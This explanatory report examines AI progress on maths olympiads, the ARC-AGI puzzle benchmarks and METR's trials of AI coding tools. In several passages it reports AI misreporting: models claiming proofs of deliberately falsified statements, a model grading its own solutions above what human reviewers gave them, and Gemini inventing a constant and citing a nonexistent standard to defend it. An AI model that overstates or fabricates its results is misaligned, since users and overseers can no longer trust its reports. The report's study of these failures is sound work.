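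The organisers of the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, agreed to grade AI solutions in December 2025, knowing that models had written them. A DeepSeek model with a harness built for proofs scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

### How the gap closed

Much of the improvement came from newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's much higher score came within days of the original test, and by 2026 released models were scoring well on new USAMO problems. Developers had continued to use large language models and reinforcement learning, so these results are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the training methods were reaching a limit.

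More computation per problem helped in some cases. When MathArena tested released models on the 2025 IMO, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. According to an Epoch AI article, this significantly increased performance, and a UCLA professor claimed a gold-medal score from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a harness and no extra training, though nobody had independently verified the claim. But in March 2025, o1-pro had cost $203 to run with no gain in score. R1 scored 2 points that month, at about 50 cents for each pass through the six problems. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points at a quarter of R1's cost. Prices per token vary, so cost is only a rough guide to computation, and the contests and graders were different. Still, a difference that large suggests that the models had improved.

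Training aimed at proofs probably also mattered. Google trained its 2025 system on proof data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach IMO problems, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. This would address the weakness that Petrov and colleagues had diagnosed, that models rewarded for final answers never learn to justify them. Since the medal-winning system combined a new model, more preparation and proof training, its score doesn't measure how much each contributed. Measuring the effect of proof training would require running the same model with and without it, at the same number of tokens.

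Better grading may be part of the explanation too. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks nearly matched the human reviewers', whereas a year earlier the automated graders had given several very poor papers almost half marks. A model that can recognise a faulty proof can discard its own bad attempts, and developers can use it to reward good proofs in training. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate, giving its own solutions 58.9% when the human reviewers gave them 47%.

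The March 2025 finding was accurate about the models tested, but it described the best systems for only about four months. Skeptics could say that olympiad problems, though new each year, come in familiar styles, and that companies have since trained for those styles. Epoch AI's account of the 2025 medals gives this argument some support. The perfect scores of 2026 make it less persuasive, because they required solving two problems that most members of a strong national team did not solve.

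Models still claim to have proofs they don't have, even though their USAMO scores have risen. MathArena took 87 statements from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the USAMO, passed only 37.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 reached 71.7%, so the problem may be shrinking, but it still claimed to have proved more than a quarter of the false statements. This test is closer to research than the USAMO is, because researchers, unlike olympiad contestants, don't know in advance that the statement they are trying to prove is true.

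## Scores on the abstract puzzles ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Models can practise for an olympiad, as human contestants do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has tried since 2019 to design tests that nobody can practise for. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence because it depends so heavily on prior knowledge and experience. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people who know the same card games learn a new one, and one plays it well after five hands while the other needs five hundred. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, even if they end up equally good.

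He turned the idea into a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, that require no language or facts about the world, only abilities he considers innate in humans, such as counting or seeing that a group of cells forms one object. For years the puzzles gave skeptics some of their best evidence. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed around 34%.

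In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the original puzzles, and 88% with far more computing power, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. The puzzles were also known to be flawed, because a good score could simply reflect computing power. Teams in a 2020 contest had between them solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly with programs that tried enormous numbers of possible rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a very different test, ARC-AGI-3, a year later.

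### Inferring a rule from coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker has to work out the unstated rule that links them and apply it to a new "before" grid. In one puzzle, the grid contains coloured rectangles with holes in them, and each of the other shapes with holes must take the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes. People see the grids in colour, while language models receive them as rows of digits that stand for colours.

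An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the test-taker gets two attempts. The score is the share of puzzles solved.

ARC Prize gives the human baseline as 100% because it tested 407 members of the public in person and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. Chollet and colleagues report that 66% of all attempts succeeded. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the whole series, puts the average individual's score at 60%. A model that scores 70% therefore does better than the average volunteer, although it still fails puzzles that some ordinary people can solve.

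### The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores

In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%, and no other model did better. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. Nine months later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. ARC Prize measured all the scores below itself, on "semi-private" puzzles, which it never publishes but has to send to the companies' servers during a test:

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
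|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | |
| By December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | |

The figures for December 2025 to February 2026 come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the last figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. According to the article, Opus 5 only matched the previous best score on ARC-AGI-2, so by then the test could hardly distinguish between the leading models.

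Vahdati and colleagues interpret the scores more pessimistically. Their central finding is that every kind of system scores lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, often solving only a half or a third as many puzzles. Because ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take more steps, they infer that the systems are fundamentally weak at combining known rules in new ways.

People also score lower on the harder test. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average individual scores 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a loss of about a fifth. GPT-5.2 Pro lost 40% of its score and Opus 4.5 lost 53%, so these 2025 models did lose a larger share than people. But Gemini 3 Deep Think went from 96.0% to 84.6%, a loss of 12%, and Opus 5 lost about 7%. The human averages come from different groups of people tested in different ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, the models' losses shrank this much in a few months, in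 models of the same broad type, so the weakness doesn't look fundamental.

### What a solved puzzle costs

Cost matters more here than on most tests because Chollet's definition of intelligence is about efficiency. A system that writes a thousand answers and picks the best hasn't learned the rule quickly. The o3 preview did something close to this. According to Vahdati and colleagues, it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by producing 1,024 answers per puzzle, and 75.7% with only six. The higher score cost about 175 times as much.

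A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that this was 390 times cheaper than o3, which they put at about $4,500 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues' estimate of $20,000 would make the factor about 1,700. The survey plays down the saving because it probably came from running fewer attempts at once and owed little to more efficient reasoning. This distinction is strange, because a model that gets a higher score from fewer attempts must be making better attempts, which is what more efficient reasoning would look like.

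Vahdati and colleagues also estimate that a person costs $0.30 to $0.60 per puzzle, based on a minute or two of work at median wages, and that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much for comparable results. Google's Gemini 3 Flash is an exception in their data. It solved 84.7% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.17 each, which is cheaper than the human estimate and more accurate than the average person. On ARC-AGI-2 it cost $0.23 per puzzle but solved only 33.6%.

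The human cost figure depends on how it is calculated. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 volunteers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, or roughly $5 per test grid attempted, before bonuses. By that measure, Opus 4.6 was already cheaper than the volunteers in February 2026.

### Signs of practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize has a more serious doubt about the first two tests. Developers can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this would cover the possible puzzles so densely that the hidden ones would resemble ones the model had trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the team believes this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally".

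Its evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning during a test. The model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct pairings of colours and digits in ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC or the colours, so the model must have recognised the format from rows of digits alone.

This shows that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, which is unsurprising, since Chollet has published hundreds of the puzzles and researchers have shared code for solving them. It doesn't show that Gemini was trained on the hidden puzzles, or that Google generated millions of imitations. Recognising the format would make the digits easier to interpret, but the model would still have to find each rule.

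There is public evidence that training on synthetic imitations of the puzzles raises scores. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia, trained a small model on about 266,000 of them and scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, within the contest's tight limits on computing power. Vahdati and colleagues suggest that the large companies' gains may also come mostly from such training, but they can't confirm this because the companies don't disclose their training data.

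Testing the same models on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle is a better check. In ARC Prize's tests, Opus 4.6 solved 93.0% of ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% of ARC-AGI-2, but it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, whose full version came out weeks later.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small computer games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or even the goal. A game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

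One game, which ARC Prize identifies only by the code tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. New players must work out by experiment how to move, what the other shapes do and what counts as winning. Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough that a player may pass it by luck, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that some of the people who tried each game solved it.

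The scoring rule rewards players for learning quickly. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took and uses roughly the middle one as the baseline. A model's score for that level is

(actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

so a model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%. Models that beat the baseline get a limited bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. The test cuts a model off once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline.

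These rules make ARC-AGI-3 scores look very different from ARC-AGI-2 scores. A model that finished every level of every game but needed twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, which is what a model would get for completing only the first level of about four of the 55 semi-private games, using as many actions as people do. However, thinking time between moves does not affect the score.

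Vahdati and colleagues present a decline in scores from 93.0% to 68.8% to 13%, the last of these on ARC-AGI-3. The 13% comes from a 2025 preview contest with only six games. The winning entry was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and ARC Prize describes its approach as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. The score therefore can't be compared with those of language models on the other two tests.

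### From 0.50% to 62.7%

At the launch in March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize then changed the scoring, which had originally used the second-best of the ten people as the baseline. The April edition of its paper puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. A newsletter writer, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the next steps up to July, and the rest come from The Decoder and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

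| Date in 2026 | Model and conditions | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | ARC Prize |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
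| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

Alberto found the 7.8% scandalously low for a model that worked on open mathematical problems yet failed at games most readers could play. He also found it scandalously high compared with every earlier model's score, and noted that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend held. If one accepts the 99.9% score, they did so by September.

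### The dispute over harnesses

The two September scores differ because Astra ran in two different harnesses. ARC Prize originally wanted no harnesses on its official leaderboard because of results like those from a harness built at Duke University. That harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. The researchers had designed the harness around a few known games, and its strategies didn't carry over to others. ARC Prize concluded that such scores measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harness.

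In the official test, every model received the same short prompt and no tools. Each model could carry forward what it had written in its replies, but it lost its private reasoning after each action.

In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with two features of its ordinary programming interface. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long session, which the official test cut off. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in official tests.

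The 38.3% score is OpenAI's own. It is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI's title uses the word "tripled", so the two figures probably don't cover the same games. OpenAI may have used the 25 public games, which are easier, because ARC Prize keeps the others private.

Chollet partly conceded. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but considers general settings fair if any customer can use them. He accepted that companies using different settings would create "a potential parity issue", but was content as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

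When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also uses the company's own tools for managing memory, in Astra's case retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each full run to the nearest $100:

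| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

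Only scores from the Standard harness can be compared between companies, because a Provider Adapter score depends partly on how good a company's memory tools are. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the claim that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. Many articles compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, against 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, which is still a very large gain in two months.

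TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Unlike Duke's harness, the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games. It only lets the model remember more of what it has done. OpenAI had given Sol the same two features in July and reached 38.3%, so the features alone can't explain a score of 99.9%. Because the human volunteers could also remember their thoughts between moves, the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing it with other models.

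With the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model with its private reasoning switched off reasons in its replies, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little private reasoning reasons there instead and then loses it. This would fit OpenAI's complaint that the official test measured memory as much as reasoning. Comparing how much Astra wrote in its replies at the two settings could test this explanation.

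### What Astra's score establishes

ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need to explore far more than people do, but it concedes that this was wrong. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average it took 51.7% fewer per level.

The replays partly show how Astra did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and what each control did. In one game, it noted where to click to shorten, lengthen or rotate coloured bars, then wrote its plan as an ordered list of changes. In another test, where it could write and run code, Astra built small programs for each game. For tu93, it first wrote one to find a way through the maze, and later added others for combat and the patrols. ARC Prize treats that test separately because the volunteers did not have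 these tools.

The 99.9% run used actions efficiently but was expensive, at $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its volunteers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It also mentions that the electricity a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, but this compares a person's energy cost with a company's retail price, which covers much more than energy.

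Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect practice as well. ARC Prize made the 110 hidden games different from the public ones so that training on the public games would help little. But once the format was public, a company could commission thousands of similar games for training. These doubts first arose with Opus 5, because Anthropic had developed it after the format came out. ARC Prize attributed the model's jump to 30.2% to stronger reasoning.

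An independent test casts some doubt on that. Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

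Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. One private collection is limited evidence, and scores on it still improved, though by less. Running Astra on games like Ning's with both harnesses would help show how far its ability extends.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" but says it is not claiming that the model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games can't show that a system meets this definition, because they have fixed rules and a clear end, unlike most of what people learn to do. ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched the test, before Astra's success, that saturating it would not prove AGI.

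### How Chollet's position has moved

Chollet has revised his view of the current paradigm more than once, each time in response to a score. In December 2024, he and his colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that five months of attempts at a $600,000 grand prize had failed to beat ARC-AGI-1, which they called "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". The same month, he called o3's score on that test "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes this remark, argues that o3 is not AGI, and questions whether ARC-AGI-1 is a suitable test of intelligence.

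Chollet had held that making models bigger would not produce general reasoning, and he could reasonably say that o3 didn't refute this, because it succeeded by reasoning at length about each puzzle. Models that had only been pre-trained still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But his view of language models as a whole did change. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems unlike those in their training. It also predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

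That is far from the position of Marcus, who doubts that the models are reliable enough to be worth their cost. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a narrower skeptical claim. It argues that reasoning models can automate any field that the underlying model knows well and that has an exact way to check answers. People can reason about something new without either condition, so the paper concludes that the models' reasoning remains tied to their knowledge.

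Efficiency was central to this argument. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the foundation's annual report, *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), described the remaining gap in accuracy as mostly a matter of engineering, but said that closing the gap in efficiency would take new scientific ideas. The report presented ARC-AGI-3, then upcoming, as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn from their actions. Eight months later, Astra beat the human baseline on that comparison.

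In a post about Astra that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize accepts that the model can build a working picture of an unfamiliar world and reach goals without instructions, which is what the test was meant to measure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning models are limited to familiar fields, unless OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI systems can improve themselves. If it kept the format secret until the first models had taken the test, nobody could train models for that format, and a high score would be much harder to dismiss.

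## The randomized trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

Puzzles and contests test what a model can do by itself, so they don't show whether people get more done with its help. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a trial that tested this, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools, but they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

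Fortune presented the result as a challenge to the dominant view that AI makes workplaces more efficient. Skeptics have cited it as evidence that the tools are less useful than their users think.

### Real tasks and a coin flip

Most earlier trials had given developers artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, and those with AI were 56% faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time they spent on it by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval.

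METR's team wanted to study ordinary work, so they recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and the projects had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that seemed likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Together they completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

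Developers could use any AI tool on the first group of tasks, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could use search engines on the second group, but no generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after another developer reviewed the code.

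Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. This is a weakness of studies that count lines of code or completed tasks, since AI can make code wordier and developers can split one job into several. METR's own data illustrate the problem. Relative to the forecast size of the task, developers wrote 47% more code when they could use AI, and still took longer. (The difference in the amount of code could be chance.)

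### The calculation behind the 19%

Becker and colleagues define the effect as a change in time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

An effect of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI, and +100% would mean that they took twice as long. Dividing the two raw averages gives +34%. But the coin flips had happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group. The developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI on average, against 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

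log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. On a logarithmic scale, adding β is the same as multiplying the time by e^β, so the equation assumes that AI lengthens or shortens every task by the same proportion. The estimate of β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, hence the 19%. Including the forecasts doesn't bias the result, because the developers made them before the coin flip.

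The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from +2% to +39%. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent, although they come from only 16 developers. When the researchers accounted for this by resampling developers and then tasks within each developer, the interval became somewhat wider, and an interval that starts at +2% can't widen much before it includes zero. Still, three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the average doesn't depend on one or two bad cases.

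The slowdown also appeared in several checks on how METR measured time. On tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports. Among developers who finished every task they had committed to, it was 21%. About 12% of tasks had no review time because nobody had reviewed the code by the end of the study. Even when METR filled in the missing times with values that strongly favoured AI, the slowdown was 14%.

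### The gap between felt and measured speed

The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. These are all the estimates, as changes in the time a task takes:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, before the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, before the result | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
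| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The finding that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up is more secure than the finding that AI slows them down. Even if the true effect were a 2% slowdown, the favourable end of the interval, the developers would still have been wrong by more than 20 points. METR wrote in a later post that its staff had considered making the overestimate their headline for this reason, and because they expected it to hold in more settings. They put the slowdown first because they were confident they had measured it correctly, and because they thought playing it down would mislead readers if METR's own view of AI was too favourable.

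The developers could estimate task times reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to cut their time the most, by a third or more. But they overestimated AI's benefit on nearly all kinds of tasks.

### Why the developers slowed down

Developers could ignore AI whenever they liked. If they had judged it correctly and cared only about speed, they would have stopped using it whenever it slowed them down, and it could not have slowed them down on average. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism about AI as a separate cause of the slowdown. They considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, mixed or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six.

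Two of the other supported causes concern the developers' knowledge. They were slower with AI on kinds of task they knew well, where AI had less to add. One said that if he maintained a very specialised part of the code, an agent could not do better than him. Some found AI very useful on unfamiliar tasks, and one thought it had saved him three hours on a tool he had never used. Developers also rely on unwritten knowledge that they found hard to explain to a model, such as which odd-looking line they must keep so that old data still works.

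The remaining two concern the AI tools. Developers reported that models did worse in large, complicated projects, sometimes editing unrelated parts of a file. The output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In a sample of recorded tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. This fits Marcus's argument that models are too unreliable to be worth their cost, at least for people who could have done the work quickly themselves.

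Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test causes separately, and they call this part of their analysis speculative. One cause they left as unclear, that developers may have traded some speed for ease, deserves some weight. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. That trade may be sensible, but measuring time alone would show only the slowdown.

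### One participant's account

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, described his part in the trial in an essay on domenic.me. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces most of a web browser in JavaScript. He completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, over about a month of weekends.

He expected one of the AI tasks, speeding up a slow test, to take 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours. Writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. The agent kept ignoring the project's conventions, although the neighbouring files were full of examples, and it got stuck on simple jobs such as sorting filenames. Even after he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again, and he would have to restart it.

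Denicola was also surprised by how badly models turned web standards into code, since the standards are almost code already. He blames outdated training data. Older styling rules in web pages each have a numbered constant, but newer ones do not. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a constant for a new rule, gave it the value 16, and defended it by citing a "combined, effective standard" that doesn't exist. The model followed a pattern from its training instead of the text it was supposed to follow, which resembles the failure that Zhao and colleagues produced in their small models.

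He thinks AI felt faster because it made dull work more engaging. Getting an agent to write dozens of similar tests became a game that he enjoyed more than writing them himself, but he doesn't think it saved time. Without AI, he simply wrote code he knew well.

Some tasks without AI also missed their forecasts by a wide margin, so he infers little from his own overruns and trusts the average over all 246 tasks. His account shows how AI can waste an expert's time, but 19 tasks are too few to show how often it does.

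### How far the result extends

The study had only sixteen developers, and METR found them partly through its professional contacts. People who depend heavily on AI may have declined to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though no developer raised the concern during recruitment. One participant said afterwards that he would probably not take part again because he would lose access to AI for some tasks.

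Critics also attributed the slowdown to inexperience with the tools. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. METR found no clear difference between developers who had used Cursor and those who hadn't, and no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after publication, another developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He was slower with AI, and the experienced group's advantage disappears when his tasks are included. With only two developers in that group, there is too little data to settle whether long practice helps.

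Denicola had little experience with agents but doubts that this mattered much, because he found them easy to learn. But he says that if he did the work again, he would write detailed instructions for all nine AI tasks and run nine agents at once, reviewing one agent's work while the others continued. The trial had him work on one task at a time, so it couldn't measure that approach.

The tools have changed a great deal since the trial. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. Cursor had only just made its agent the default, and Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 February. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could speed up the same developers on the same projects. They also describe early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects without help, but left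 out documentation, tests or required formatting. This helps reconcile the slowdown with METR's earlier finding that agents could complete some software tasks that take people an hour or two. Those tasks are checked automatically, and a strict human reviewer might send back code that passes.

METR agrees with the objection about familiar code. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large gains from AI tools on small new projects, or for people working in code they don't know. They don't claim that their developers represent most programmers.

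A later re-analysis, published online, puts a number on this uncertainty. METR's confidence interval covers the luck of which tasks went to which group, but not how the effect would change with other developers or other projects. A single trial contains no information about that, so the analyst borrowed it from elsewhere, using collections of medical and economic trials to estimate how much results usually differ between trials of the same thing. The model then has two layers:

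measured effect = average effect across settings + difference specific to this trial + chance

Under five versions of the borrowed assumptions, the probability that AI slowed developers on average across settings ranged from 66% to 79%. A repeat of the trial could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in time to almost a tripling. For the conditions METR tested, the same model still gives a probability of more than 97% that AI slowed people down.

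These probabilities depend on how well medical and economic trials represent trials of coding tools, which nobody can check until there are more trials of coding tools. They also describe the tools of early 2025, so they are not the probabilities that AI slows developers today. The re-analysis is most useful as a reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a general fact about programming.

### The follow-up that developers avoided

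METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported in February that they no longer trusted the method. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. The raw results were:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
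|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI, although METR (2026) describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown. Denicola's essay uses the opposite convention, giving the first trial's interval as −40% to −2%, where minus means slower. An 18% cut in time raises output per hour by about 22%, because work that used to take 100 minutes now takes 82.

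Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so neither group's result is clear evidence of a speed-up by itself. The evidence of a change between the trials is a little stronger, because the gap between +19% and −18% is more than twice its margin of uncertainty, on a rough calculation that treats the trials as independent. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not be typical of the rest.

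The new developers' result doesn't fit METR's explanation for the slowdown in the first trial very well. Many of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where that explanation predicts larger savings, yet they appeared to save less time than the returning developers. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

METR's main worry was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

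Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on five of them and halves the time on the other five, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure no saving. It will also underestimate the saving if the people who benefit most from AI don't take part.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made some of them less willing to accept a task without AI. So METR can't attribute all the refusals to better tools, although its interviews suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main reason.

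These gaps probably make the measured time saving too small, and METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. Other problems are harder to assess. Some developers submitted a task, learned that they couldn't use AI on it, and never finished it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on a second, and struggled to say how much time each had taken. Counting only the minutes they spent on the first task would understate how long it took with AI, and counting all the time until the agent stopped would overstate it.

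Another online re-analysis used METR's published data to estimate the effect of the missing tasks. AI reduced completion time by about 6% over the whole sample and by about 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. The analyst then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave an overall saving of 20%. This estimate relies on a guess about unobserved tasks, and it would not account for any that were more favourable than those in the data, such as the one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without.

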